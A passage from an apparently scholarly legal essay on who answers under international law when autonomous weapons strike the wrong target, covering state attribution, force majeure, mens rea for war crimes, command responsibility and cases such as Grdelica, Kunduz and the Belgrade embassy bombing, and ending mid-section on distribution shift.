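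Pacholska acknowledges an awkward consequence of this account. If the state's responsibility rests on a commander's wrongful decision, someone has to accuse the commander. She thinks that would be unfair if a very complex weapon had passed its legal review, was used in conditions like those of its tests, and still malfunctioned. She therefore proposes that the law treat future "fully autonomous" weapons as agents of the state, much like its officials, so that the state could be held responsible without anyone blaming the commander. By "fully autonomous" she means a machine that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people gave it. She says no such weapon exists, and the Zaporizhzhia drone, with its list of object types, would not qualify.

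Gaeta's account is the most convincing of the three, partly because it makes this proposal unnecessary. If an attack is the state's act whenever its forces carry it out, nobody has to find the commander at fault or stretch the idea of an agent. The International Court of Justice has defined an agent as "any person through whom" an organisation acts, which does not obviously include a drone. Gaeta also gives a practical reason for resisting any doubt about attribution. States already reveal little about their attacks, and they could use such doubt to blame software that nobody can explain.

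Attribution is harder when a state supplies the weapon and an armed group uses it. The International Court of Justice requires proof that the state had effective control over the operation in which the violation occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, meaning a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. Zigane prefers this looser test for weapons that use AI, because opaque software makes it harder to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

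### Duties that begin before launch

A state can break the law with a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone. Boutin derives several duties from existing treaty obligations, chiefly the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for their rules and the obligation to review new weapons. A state that trains targeting software must build it so that soldiers can use it lawfully, and must stop or redesign the project if they can't. A state that buys the software must test it and question the supplier. Neither commercial secrecy nor its own decision not to ask excuses the state from these duties.

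These duties apply during the months when people choose the training images, run the tests and decide that the results are good enough. A state could therefore prove that a Molniya's steering failed and still have to answer for sending an untested type of drone into a city.

Enforcement is weak because states can keep their weapons reviews secret. Another government will usually learn about a poor review only after an attack has gone wrong, and perhaps not even then.

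### Is an honest mistake a breach?

Under the First Additional Protocol, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Lawyers disagree about whether an army breaks this rule when it attacks civilians it honestly and reasonably mistook for fighters.

Pacholska tests this with an invented case in which an automated gun guards a military base near the front. The gun identifies threats by whether people carry weapons, come within a set distance and ignore warnings. One evening, villagers fleeing an armed group run towards the base across dark fields, carrying machetes for protection. They do not react to the lights and loudspeakers. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and the commander orders the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires without human approval.

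She thinks the second version is clearly unlawful, because the sentries were there and nobody consulted them. In the first, she assumes the commander could have done nothing more and concludes that there was no breach. It makes no difference to her whether the false information came from a computer or a sentry.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic defended a similar test in a 2020 series on the blog EJIL: Talk! He argued that a mistake of fact prevents a breach if it was both honest and reasonable. The attackers must have really believed what they claim, and their belief must be one that a careful commander with the same information would have shared, so a sincere but careless belief does not prevent a breach.

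Several kinds of evidence support this view. Directing an attack at someone seems to imply knowing who they are. Britain's High Court described the rule in 2017 as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", though the case concerned arms exports to Saudi Arabia and the court may not have needed to decide the point. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also read intent into the rule. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly judged it necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. But that was a criminal trial, and the standard for convicting a person may be wrong for a claim against a state.

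Gaeta takes the opposite view, that a state can breach many of the rules on targeting, including the ban on attacking civilians, even through an honest and reasonable mistake. The best argument for this comes from the text of the protocol. Its separate list of grave breaches, for which individuals face prosecution, requires that the attacker acted "wilfully". The drafters evidently knew how to require a state of mind, and they left it out of the basic rule.

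International judges have rarely decided such questions in a claim between states. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which heard claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war, came close in 2005. It accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed Ethiopian civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". Pacholska reads this as a clear holding that the rule requires intent.

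The passage is weaker evidence than she suggests. Shells that damage houses near a front line may have been aimed at soldiers, so the commission was not considering gunners who mistook civilians for fighters. It also gave indiscriminate attacks as an example of unlawful conduct, and an attack can be indiscriminate even if the attacker does not want to hit civilians. The commission held Eritrea liable for bombs that struck a school in Mekele because Eritrea had failed to take precautions, and did not find that it had meant to hit the school.

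In practice the dispute affects few cases, because an army that took too little care has broken the rule on precautions anyway. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The crew thought it was a different building. Pacholska treats the attack as a breach of both precautions and distinction, because the mistake resulted from inadequate checks. The US military disciplined sixteen people but found no war crime, according to *Mistakes in War*, a 2024 legal study. Those conclusions are compatible, since a state can break the law through carelessness that does not make anyone a criminal.

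With an autonomous weapon, it is less obvious whose mistake to examine. A drone has no beliefs, but the people who launched it believed that it would attack only lawful targets in that place at that time. Whether their belief was reasonable depends on what the tests had shown and how closely the test conditions matched the place of the attack. If they had never seen any test results, their belief could hardly be reasonable, even if it was sincere.

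### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding more than 20 people. The bombs worked and hit the building the crew had aimed at.

The United States said it had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres from the embassy. Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, travelled to Beijing that June to explain. Intelligence officers had the agency's street address and had estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets, a method far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The military's databases of buildings to avoid still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Later reviews of the target relied on the same databases, so they missed the error.

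China never accepted this explanation. Even if it is entirely true, it meets only the first half of Milanovic's test. The planners honestly believed they had found the arms agency, but the belief was unreasonable, because an embassy's address is public and three separate safeguards had failed. The bombing therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Gaeta and Pacholska, since on either view the United States had broken at least the rule on precautions.

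It is less clear what the United States admitted. It apologised, and in July 1999 it agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling the payment voluntary and accepting no legal liability. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the damaged building, while China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. Some lawyers say such voluntary payments prove that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations. Pacholska, who would welcome that conclusion, calls the argument feeble because states pay on the same terms after obvious violations.

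### Can a malfunction excuse a breach?

Force majeure may excuse a state that breached an obligation. Under Article 23 of the Commission's text, it applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it "materially impossible" to comply. The excuse is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk of it.

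Two of the lawyers who have considered weapons that fail make opposite claims about this excuse:

- Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, holds that a state is always responsible when its own weapons malfunction, and that force majeure should never excuse it for an autonomous one.
- Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction "is usually considered force majeure". She distinguishes it from a flaw in the design, which a proper weapons review should have found.

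Neither claim fits the text well. The requirement that the event be unforeseen supports Albader's position. The commentary excludes events that the state foresaw or that were "of an easily foreseeable kind". On this reading, neither a jammed fin nor a cluster-munition dud could easily count as unforeseen, because armies know that both happen. Albader argues that autonomous weapons have been known to malfunction since 2007, when the South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers. That example is odd because the official inquiry blamed a broken part, but better ones now exist.

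She is less convincing on control. She argues that a malfunction is never beyond the state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon. But the International Law Commission accepts the excuse when damage or bad weather forces a military aircraft into another country's airspace, even though the state chose to fly it. Choosing to use a machine therefore isn't enough to rule out the excuse.

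Material impossibility is a demanding test. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, France pleaded force majeure for not returning two agents it had removed from a Pacific island. The tribunal held that compliance must be absolutely impossible, not just more difficult. Whether a missile failure meets this test depends on when the test is applied, because nobody can make the missile miss a crowd once its fin has jammed, but the crew could have held their fire an hour earlier.

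The exception for the state's own conduct makes that earlier moment relevant again. According to the commentary, the exception applies only if the state's role was substantial, so a state can still rely on the plea if it merely contributed in good faith through something that looks unwise only in hindsight. But the plea fails if the situation arose from the state's neglect, even when the injury itself was accidental.

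States have paid or promised to pay for accidental harm attributed to carelessness. In 1906 a French warship was holding rifle practice off the Chinese port of Chefoo when a bullet fatally wounded Lieutenant England, an officer on a passing American ship. The United States agreed that it was an accident, but argued that proper care would have avoided it, and obtained reparation. In the First World War, German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds and a French airman bombed Porrentruy, both towns in neutral Switzerland. The explanation in both cases was negligence by the airmen, and their governments promised to punish them and pay for the damage. India would also have had difficulty avoiding responsibility by calling the missile it fired into Pakistan in 2022 an accident, since its own air force found that officers had left the firing cables connected.

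Albader relies most on the exception for assumed risk. She argues that a state which uses an autonomous weapon knowing it might malfunction has accepted that risk, so any plea of force majeure that has not already failed must fail here. The commentary's test is stricter, because a state must assume the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. A state does not make that commitment to the people below just by launching a drone. Albader compares a 1972 treaty under which states pay for any damage their space objects cause on the ground, but those states agreed to this in writing, which counts against her argument. She also urges governments to adopt rules making clear that they accept all the risks of autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if using the weapons were enough to assume those risks.

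That leaves a narrow excuse, which could cover a failure that nobody could easily have foreseen, in a weapon that the state had tested and maintained, during an attack that it had planned properly. A hidden crack in a new part might qualify. Pacholska's "usually" is too generous for any weapon with a known failure rate. Albader's "always" is too strict for a freak accident, but her conclusion will mostly be right for autonomous weapons, because their makers expect some wrong choices and try to measure how many.

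A state has its best chance of successfully pleading force majeure when an enemy has sabotaged its weapon. Suppose that an enemy corrupts the data on which a navy trains its armed underwater drones, and one of them sinks a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers. If the enemy did this before the navy's final tests, the tests should have revealed it. If the enemy broke through good defences after the tests, the event looks much more like force majeure. Albader would reject the plea even then, because everyone knows that hackers attack computers. But people also know that storms blow aircraft off course, and that can still count as force majeure.

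What counts as unforeseen also changes as weapons spread. For example, one navy's drones might approach another's to identify them by sonar. The second group jams the signal, the first fires warning shots, and the second sinks the first. Ten years ago both states might have said that nobody could have expected two such machines to meet, but a navy should expect it now.

Under Article 26 of the Commission's text, no excuse applies to an act that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. In 2022 the Commission listed the basic rules of humanitarian law among these norms. If the ban on attacking civilians is one of those rules, force majeure cannot excuse a breach of it.

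The other point helps the state. If a missile aimed at a tank hits a house because a fin jammed, the attackers may never have made the house "the object of attack", in which case the state has committed no breach and needs no excuse. Pacholska notes that lawyers have traditionally treated harm from technical errors this way, though she doubts that doing so would be wise for every malfunction of military AI. A state that committed no breach owes nothing under these rules, whereas one with a valid excuse would have to show what went wrong and may still owe compensation for the loss.

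### Two warships in innocent passage

The rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality apply once an armed conflict exists. Separate rules determine whether a state may use force against another at all. The UN Charter forbids it, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Whether a state answers for the same malfunction can differ between the two sets of rules.

In a scenario from recent legal scholarship, a state builds armed underwater drones that stay at sea indefinitely and launch missiles if they detect an attack on the state. The drones pass the navy's standard tests. Two foreign warships then cross the state's territorial waters in innocent passage, the right of any ship to pass through peacefully. The drones misread this as the start of an attack and sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing, a setting that made the drones too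 quick to see threats, or something the engineers never identify.

Whether the state wrongly resorted to force depends on how much care the law expects of it, and neither the Charter nor the Commission's text specifies this. There are three main candidates:

| Standard | What the state must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | That an attack really was under way | Breach |
| Objective reasonableness | Good faith, sound data, realistic tests and a proper weapons review | Depends on the evidence |
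| "Abundance of caution" | All of that, plus very high confidence in the system, attempts to hack it and trials against a rival system | Probably a breach |

Strict liability fits the words of the Charter best, since a state that defends itself by mistake has not suffered an armed attack. But governments have been reluctant to read the Charter so strictly. After shooting down Iran Air 655, the United States suggested that a mistaken belief in an attack might not make a state responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. Milanovic tentatively accepts a limited version of this, which would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction when the danger leaves "no moment for deliberation", an American formula from the 1840s.

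It is doubtful that the drones qualify even for the leniency the law shows a captain who has a minute to decide. The law is lenient because a minute is too short to check everything. The drones also acted quickly, but the state had years to choose their sensitivity, the waters they operated in and whether a person should confirm each launch, so a mistake in those choices has little in common with a captain's hurried error.

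Suppose the drones wrongly attack one passing ship in 10,000. If testers stage 3,000 realistic passages, they will see no error about 74 percent of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), and can pass the drones in good faith. But if 20,000 ships sail by each year, the drones will wrongly attack two of them on average, and the chance of at least one such attack is about 86 percent. The testers also don't know the true rate. At 95 percent confidence, 3,000 trials without an error show only that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, which would still allow about 20 wrong attacks a year. A reasonable government would estimate the number of wrong attacks to expect each year before it left the drones at sea.

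The strictest standard, "abundance of caution", might not have prevented the error. An error this rare can go undetected through a great deal of testing, although the standard's supporters argue that very thorough testing should have prevented it. The standard's main advantage is that it would push a state that could not reach the required confidence towards a different design, such as drones that only raise an alarm.

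Under the wartime rules, by contrast, warships are military objectives, so distinction does not protect them, and proportionality raises no problem if no civilians were nearby. If the state had also reviewed the drones properly, it may have broken no wartime rule, even though it sank two ships that were doing nothing wrong.

The two sets of rules could also lead to different results at Zaporizhzhia. If the filling station had been a lawful target, and a freak failure had thrown the drone off course despite careful planning, Russia might have had a defence under the wartime rules. But the UN General Assembly has declared the invasion a violation of the Charter, and in November 2022 it said that Russia must bear the legal consequences, including reparation for the injury and damage. On a widely held view, a state that starts an unlawful war answers even for harm from attacks that the wartime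 rules allow, so even a genuine malfunction would not relieve Russia of responsibility.

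## Can a commander or operator be punished for what the weapon did?

A state that breaks the law of war may owe compensation, but nobody goes to prison unless a prosecutor charges a particular person. The outcome then depends mainly on what that person knew.

Three charges are possible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The first is the war crime of attacking civilians. The second is command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The third is negligence or dereliction of duty under national military law. The charges differ in what a prosecutor must prove, who can bring the case and how heavy the penalty can be.

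### What the attacker has to know

Every war crime has a material element, which is what the accused did, and a mental element, which is what the accused intended or knew. Take a soldier who fires at a van with a family inside. Two bodies of law draw the line for the crime of attacking civilians in different places:

| State of mind | The soldier | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I and the Yugoslavia tribunal |
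|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants to kill the family | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that a family is inside | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Sees a substantial and unjustified risk of this, and fires anyway | Not guilty, on the usual reading | Guilty |
| Negligence | Never thinks of it, though a careful soldier would have | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless the statute provides otherwise. The accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), the court's appeals judges interpreted that phrase in 2014 to mean virtual certainty. The statute's drafters had considered recklessness and left it out. Under Article 32, a mistake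 of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element, so a soldier who sincerely believed that a van carried enemy troops would be innocent even if the belief was foolish.

Article 85 of the First Additional Protocol is less strict. Under it, a person commits a grave breach by "wilfully" making civilians the object of an attack that causes death or serious injury. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that "wilfully" covers someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but not ordinary negligence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the same interpretation in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Later chambers followed this interpretation.

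*Mistakes in War* argues that both standards can be valid at the same time. The International Criminal Court is a last resort for the gravest crimes, and its statute does not change the rest of international law, so national courts may still convict for recklessness. The argument is persuasive, but it helps only where a government has put recklessness into its own law and is willing to prosecute its own soldiers. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians, and Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that lawyers still debate whether that word has the same meaning as "intent" in Article 30.

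The legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects that if intent includes recklessness, every commander who bombs a lawful target while expecting some civilian deaths has intentionally attacked civilians. His objection largely fails under the usual definition of recklessness, which covers only unjustified risks, because the law treats proportionate harm to bystanders as justified. But the separate crime he proposes, recklessly attacking civilians, would be clearer than expanding the meaning of "intent".

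The Rome Statute sets a stricter test for the accused's state of mind, but its crimes of attacking civilians and civilian objects do not require that anyone die. Anyone who sent the Molniya to a filling station in Zaporizhzhia knowing that the station served only motorists would have committed the crime by directing the attack there, and the collision with a wall would be no defence.

Someone who programs a drone to attack a market is in the same legal position as someone who shells it. How much a user must know about a weapon that usually picks the right target is less clear. Some experts think users need to understand its inner workings, while others told Bo and her colleagues that users need to know only what effects it will have in a particular attack. The second view is more realistic, since few soldiers could explain a missile's guidance either. Users may generally assume that those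 who tested the weapon did so in good faith. But a user who ignores the limits in the weapon's manual has disregarded a written warning, which a prosecutor can use as evidence of what the user knew.

An operator may also fail to press the button that would stop a drone as it turns towards a bus. The First Additional Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule about omissions because its drafters could not agree on one, so it is uncertain whether the International Criminal Court could convict this operator.

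### Two bombs at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during the air war against Yugoslavia, a NATO aircraft launched two guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Both bombs hit a five-carriage passenger train that was crossing the bridge, killing at least ten people and injuring at least 15. A committee advising the prosecutor at the ICTY, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the attack. It applied the looser standard, "intention or recklessness, not simple negligence", and accepted that the bridge was a lawful target because it was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo.

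General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the airman guiding the first bomb saw the train less than a second before impact, too late to divert it. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed NATO's cockpit video, argued that the airman had much longer and deliberately aimed at the train. The committee disagreed that he had targeted the train, because the crosshairs had stayed on the bridge throughout. It thought that even if Wenz's timing was right, the airman probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

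He knew he had hit a train before he dropped the second bomb. According to Clark, he saw that the bridge was still standing, believed he still had to destroy it, circled back and aimed at the other end. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge, the train had slid forward, and the bomb struck it again. The committee was divided on whether this was reckless and did not set out the arguments on either side, but it agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

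Amnesty International was more critical, arguing that the airman was "fully aware that the train was on the bridge" and appeared to have broken the rule that attackers must call off an attack once they expect excessive civilian harm. The ICRC reproduces the passage in its casebook.

The case that the airman was reckless looks strong. Wenz estimated that the bridge was only about 50 metres long, so the other end cannot have been far from the wreck, and the airman could not see it clearly. He may have thought that it was clear of the train. But nothing in Clark's account suggests that the bridge had to fall within minutes, so it is hard to say what justified the risk. The target and the type of weapon were the same as for the first bomb, but a single wrong hit had changed what the airman knew.

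Two days later, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that turned out to include refugees, and killed about 70 to 75 people, more than had died at Grdelica. But the attackers responded better to what they learned than those at Grdelica had. At about 12:40 someone involved in the operation expressed doubt about the convoy, and at about 13:00 an order went out to stop until the target could be verified. The committee decided that neither the aircrew nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face charges, and noted that they had stopped once they suspected that civilians were there.

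### The hospital at Kunduz

In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 staff and patients. The US military blamed human errors and equipment failures. It found that neither the crew nor the special forces directing them from the ground knew the building was a medical facility. It gave sixteen people administrative penalties, and none of them faced criminal charges. According to a summary of the investigation, the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

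This explanation does not cover recklessness. A person can be unaware that a building is a hospital and still see a serious risk that it is not a military target. Sarah Knuckey and two fellow lawyers asked the government which legal test it had applied. Alex Whiting, a former war crimes prosecutor, thought recklessness would best fit a commander who could have stopped to think but did not care what kind of target it was.

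The published findings on Kunduz do not establish that anyone was guilty, because they do not show what risk each person saw, and a court cannot combine sixteen people's mistakes into one guilty mind. Proving guilt would be even harder with an autonomous weapon, because the people who chose its training data and approved its tests would also have shaped the attack, and each may have seen only a small part of the risk.

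### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility seems to offer a way round this obstacle. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes they "should have known" about, which is much easier to prove than virtual certainty. If a drone counted as a subordinate, a court could convict a commander who overlooked signs of a dangerous defect. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the doctrine a "key accountability mechanism" for such weapons, but also says it "fails" when applied to them because it was meant for human hierarchies.

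Spadaro shows why the doctrine of command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons. It requires a superior who had some degree of knowledge of a subordinate's crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Courts understand the relationship between commander and subordinate as one between two people. They look for effective control, the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. Signs of it include the power to promote, discipline and investigate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander has similar control over an autonomous weapon, since they can withdraw it or limit where and when it operates. Spadaro replies that commanders can do this with any weapon, and nobody suggests that other weapons are subordinates.

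A superior must also punish offending subordinates or report them to the authorities. Nobody can prosecute a drone, and Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating one serves the purposes of punishment, such as retribution or deterrence. If a drone were a subordinate, even a conscientious commander could never carry out this duty.

There must also be a crime for the superior to answer for. Attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker has the required state of mind, which a machine cannot have. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the outward act should be enough, because a superior can remain liable when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro points out that such excuses are exceptional for humans but would apply every time with a machine.

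Treating the human operator as the subordinate instead does not help. If the drone's choice of target surprised the operator, the operator has committed no crime for which the superior could be held responsible, so the easier test of what a commander "should have known" does not apply.

Spadaro's argument is convincing, and it does not make commanders immune from prosecution. A prosecutor can charge commanders directly for attacks they order, and needs the doctrine of command responsibility only for crimes that other people committed. The doctrine still covers a superior who learns that an operator has deliberately sent a drone against civilians and does nothing.

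Spadaro also finds the duty to prevent crimes useful because it guides what superiors do in advance. They should train operators to understand how the weapon can malfunction and how to switch it off, limit where and when it operates, and obtain reports on its attacks. The first malfunction may not involve a crime by anyone, but it puts the operator and the superior "on notice". After that, the superior may have to take the system out of service until it is fixed.

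A warning has to reach the commander to have this effect. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, that a superior must have had information pointing to crimes, and that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, apply this to cyber weapons and observe that a very fast system may give its commander no such information before it does harm. This is a good defence for a first failure, but it weakens once the commander has learned of earlier ones.

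### Negligence and dereliction of duty

National military law can punish people who never saw the risk. American military law, for example, makes it an offence to negligently fail to perform one's duties, and it defines simple negligence as failing to show the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. According to Bo and colleagues, some other states can punish certain war crimes even when soldiers commit them negligently, while others use only disciplinary or administrative measures.

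This charge fits many of the things that go wrong with complicated weapons. An officer may skip the manual, use the weapon in conditions that nobody tested, or fail to pass on a report of an earlier failure. Such a report may have gone no further before an Israeli drone killed two reservists in September 2026. The prosecutor only has to prove that a careful officer would have acted differently. That can still be difficult if the weapon's design hides its weaknesses, or if the army has taught its soldiers to trust it.

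The main drawback is that the military usually decides whether to bring a case against its own people. It may keep the result secret, as the US Navy did with most of the discipline after the USS Gettysburg shootdown. The penalty may also be small compared with the harm.

Ordinary criminal law can be far more severe. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile had brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. *Mistakes in War* quotes the court's view that the missile crew apparently took the airliner for a military aircraft. The court still found intent and premeditation, because whoever fires at a military aircraft also means to kill the people in it. But members of a state's armed forces are normally immune from ordinary criminal law for acts of war that comply with humanitarian law. The three men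 did not have this immunity, but most soldiers who launch an autonomous weapon could at least claim it.

### Do autonomous weapons widen the gap?

Sometimes all these charges fail, because nobody intended the deaths, saw a serious risk of them or was careless. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly or lawfully be held responsible.

Heller replies that war has always had such gaps. A soldier who attacks a vehicle, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Nor does one who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, as long as he or she did not suspect that it might. In Heller's view, the gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will recognise targets better.

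Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons. She argues that armies mostly combine people and machines, so human and machine errors are hard to separate. She cites press reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to suggest people as targets. One source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that he was male. If the target turns out to be a civilian, the error comes partly from the software and partly from the people who barely checked its suggestion.

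Bo adds that the missing data on soldiers' own errors may make a fair comparison impossible.

She also argues that the existing gap is not inevitable. Its causes include laws that focus on intended harm, governments reluctant to prosecute, and long chains of decisions in which everyone can blame someone else. AI would make those chains longer. She fears that courts will then blame whoever is nearest, as happened to pilots after automation took over much of the flying.

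Whether the gap grows also depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks, 50 hit the wrong target, and a court could convict someone for ten of those errors. Drones carry out another 1,000 and hit the wrong target only 20 times, but a court could convict someone for just one. The number of errors for which nobody can be convicted falls from 40 to 19, which supports Heller. But the share of errors that could lead to a conviction falls from one in five to one in twenty, and a victim's family might care more about that. If the drones were cheap enough for the army to carry out 3,000 attacks, the number of errors for which nobody can be convicted would be 57, more than the soldiers' 40, so the gap would grow even by Heller's measure.

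Heller is right about a single unexpected failure. A commander who had no reason to suspect a fault is no guiltier because the weapon was autonomous, and convicting someone merely to fill a gap in responsibility would be unjust. His argument is weaker when a weapon keeps failing. His own missile example shows this, because the soldier's innocence depends entirely on not having suspected a fault.

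Bo is right that the figures are missing, and that an existing gap does not justify a new one. Lavender is a less helpful example, because a person approved each target and a court can ask what that person believed. Bo even thinks that errors are more likely with such systems than with autonomous weapons, which if anything supports Heller. She expects courts to move towards convicting people for foreseeable risks and for failures of supervision, but the International Criminal Court's appeals judges moved in the opposite direction in 2014. Her call to hold the whole system of people and machines accountable leaves open which person should be prosecuted.

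Her article was part of a symposium on Heller's work. The symposium ended with a rejoinder from Heller (2025), *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Its title suggests that his critics had not persuaded him.

### The same weapon after one wrong strike, and after three

Imagine a colonel whose drones search a road for lorries that carry rocket launchers. Tests suggest that 0.5 percent of strikes will hit the wrong thing. But there is a 5 percent chance that the software has a flaw the tests missed, in which case 10 percent of strikes will hit the wrong thing. One of the first 20 strikes hits a refuse lorry with its rear end raised. After 40 strikes, the drones have hit three refuse lorries in total, all because of learned targeting errors.

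Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far the colonel's suspicion should rise. One wrong strike in 20 is about three times as likely if the flaw exists:

(0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) ÷ (0.005 × 0.995¹⁹) ≈ 3

The odds of a flaw therefore triple. For three wrong strikes in 40, the same calculation gives a factor of about 195.

| Wrong strikes so far | Chance that the flaw exists | Chance that the next strike is wrong | Likely charge if the colonel carries on unchanged |
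|---|---|---|---|
| None (before first use) | 5% | 1% | None, if conditions match the tests |
| One in 20 | 14% | 2% | Negligence, if nobody looks into it |
| Three in 40 | 91% | 9% | Attacking civilians, where recklessness is enough |

The figures are invented, and a court would look at what the colonel actually thought rather than apply a formula. But the figures illustrate why the third strike matters much more than the first.

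Before the first wrong strike, a commander who uses the weapon is taking a small risk that testers have measured. The prosecutor's committee at the ICTY wrote that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they sometimes fail.

One wrong strike is weak evidence of a flaw, since even a sound system has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one in 20 strikes. But it is still a warning, and a careful officer would send the footage to the maker and keep the drones off that road until the maker replied. An officer who never thinks of doing so is negligent. One who suspects a flaw but avoids asking, for fear of losing the drones, comes close to recklessness.

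After three mistaken strikes, the pattern is more damaging to the colonel than the number, because the drones attacked a refuse lorry each time. If they had come across only six refuse lorries, they had attacked half of them. The colonel now knows what the drones get wrong and could avoid most of the danger by grounding them on the mornings when refuse crews work. Ignoring such an easy precaution makes the risk unjustified. A defence lawyer could say that 37 of 40 strikes were correct, but the risk to refuse crews was much higher than that average suggests, and the colonel knew it. The colonel would have learned much less from three unrelated failures, such as a jammed fin, an old map and enemy interference.

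The International Criminal Court would probably still acquit, because a 9 percent chance is far from virtual certainty. The chance of at least one error over the next 50 strikes is about 93 percent, but any army that fires thousands of shells can be just as sure that some will go astray, and that does not mean it directs its attacks at civilians. A general who had read all three reports would also avoid conviction, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and under Article 30 the colonel has not committed one. A court that accepts recklessness could convict both the colonel and the general.

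Now suppose the maker retrains the software on pictures of refuse lorries and sends out an update. How much the colonel can trust the updated drones depends on the evidence that comes with it. If testers show the new version 30 refuse lorries in realistic conditions and it attacks none, the error rate is clearly no longer one in two. At 95 percent confidence, it is below about 10 percent. The colonel can then reasonably use the drones again, with some care around refuse lorries. If the update comes only with a note that performance has improved, the colonel has little more reason to trust the drones than before.

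Retraining can also change how the software responds to other vehicles, so a commander who discounts the old version's failures because of the retraining must also give less weight to its 37 correct strikes.

If the colonel sincerely but carelessly believes the update has fixed the problem, a recklessness charge should fail, because the colonel is no longer aware of the risk. A negligence charge could succeed, since a careful officer would have asked for the test results. If the colonel doubts the update and launches the drones anyway, the recklessness charge is as strong as before.

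What a commander knows can also be lost when someone else takes over. If successors never see the earlier reports, three commanders in a row could each have one wrong strike without any of them being reckless. The army has had all the information throughout, but a criminal court tries people one at a time. *Mistakes in War*, which draws on more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties, finds that the law judges each incident separately and has no means of dealing with a pattern. The paper therefore puts more weight on making states correct the systems that produce repeated errors than on convicting more individuals. Military law could still punish the officer who failed to hand over the reports, though probably only for dereliction of duty.

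## Is a learned targeting error a malfunction?

The colonel's drones attacked three refuse lorries, but a technician who inspected one of the unused drones would have found nothing to repair. The motors ran, the camera was sharp and the code did what its programmers intended. An army might still call the strikes a malfunction. Whether it would be right depends on what the drones' makers had specified, which can be hard to determine for a system that learns from examples.

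### How a working system picks the wrong target

One cause is distribution shift, the mismatch between a system's training or test data and what it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several kinds. Call the image *x* and its correct label *y*:

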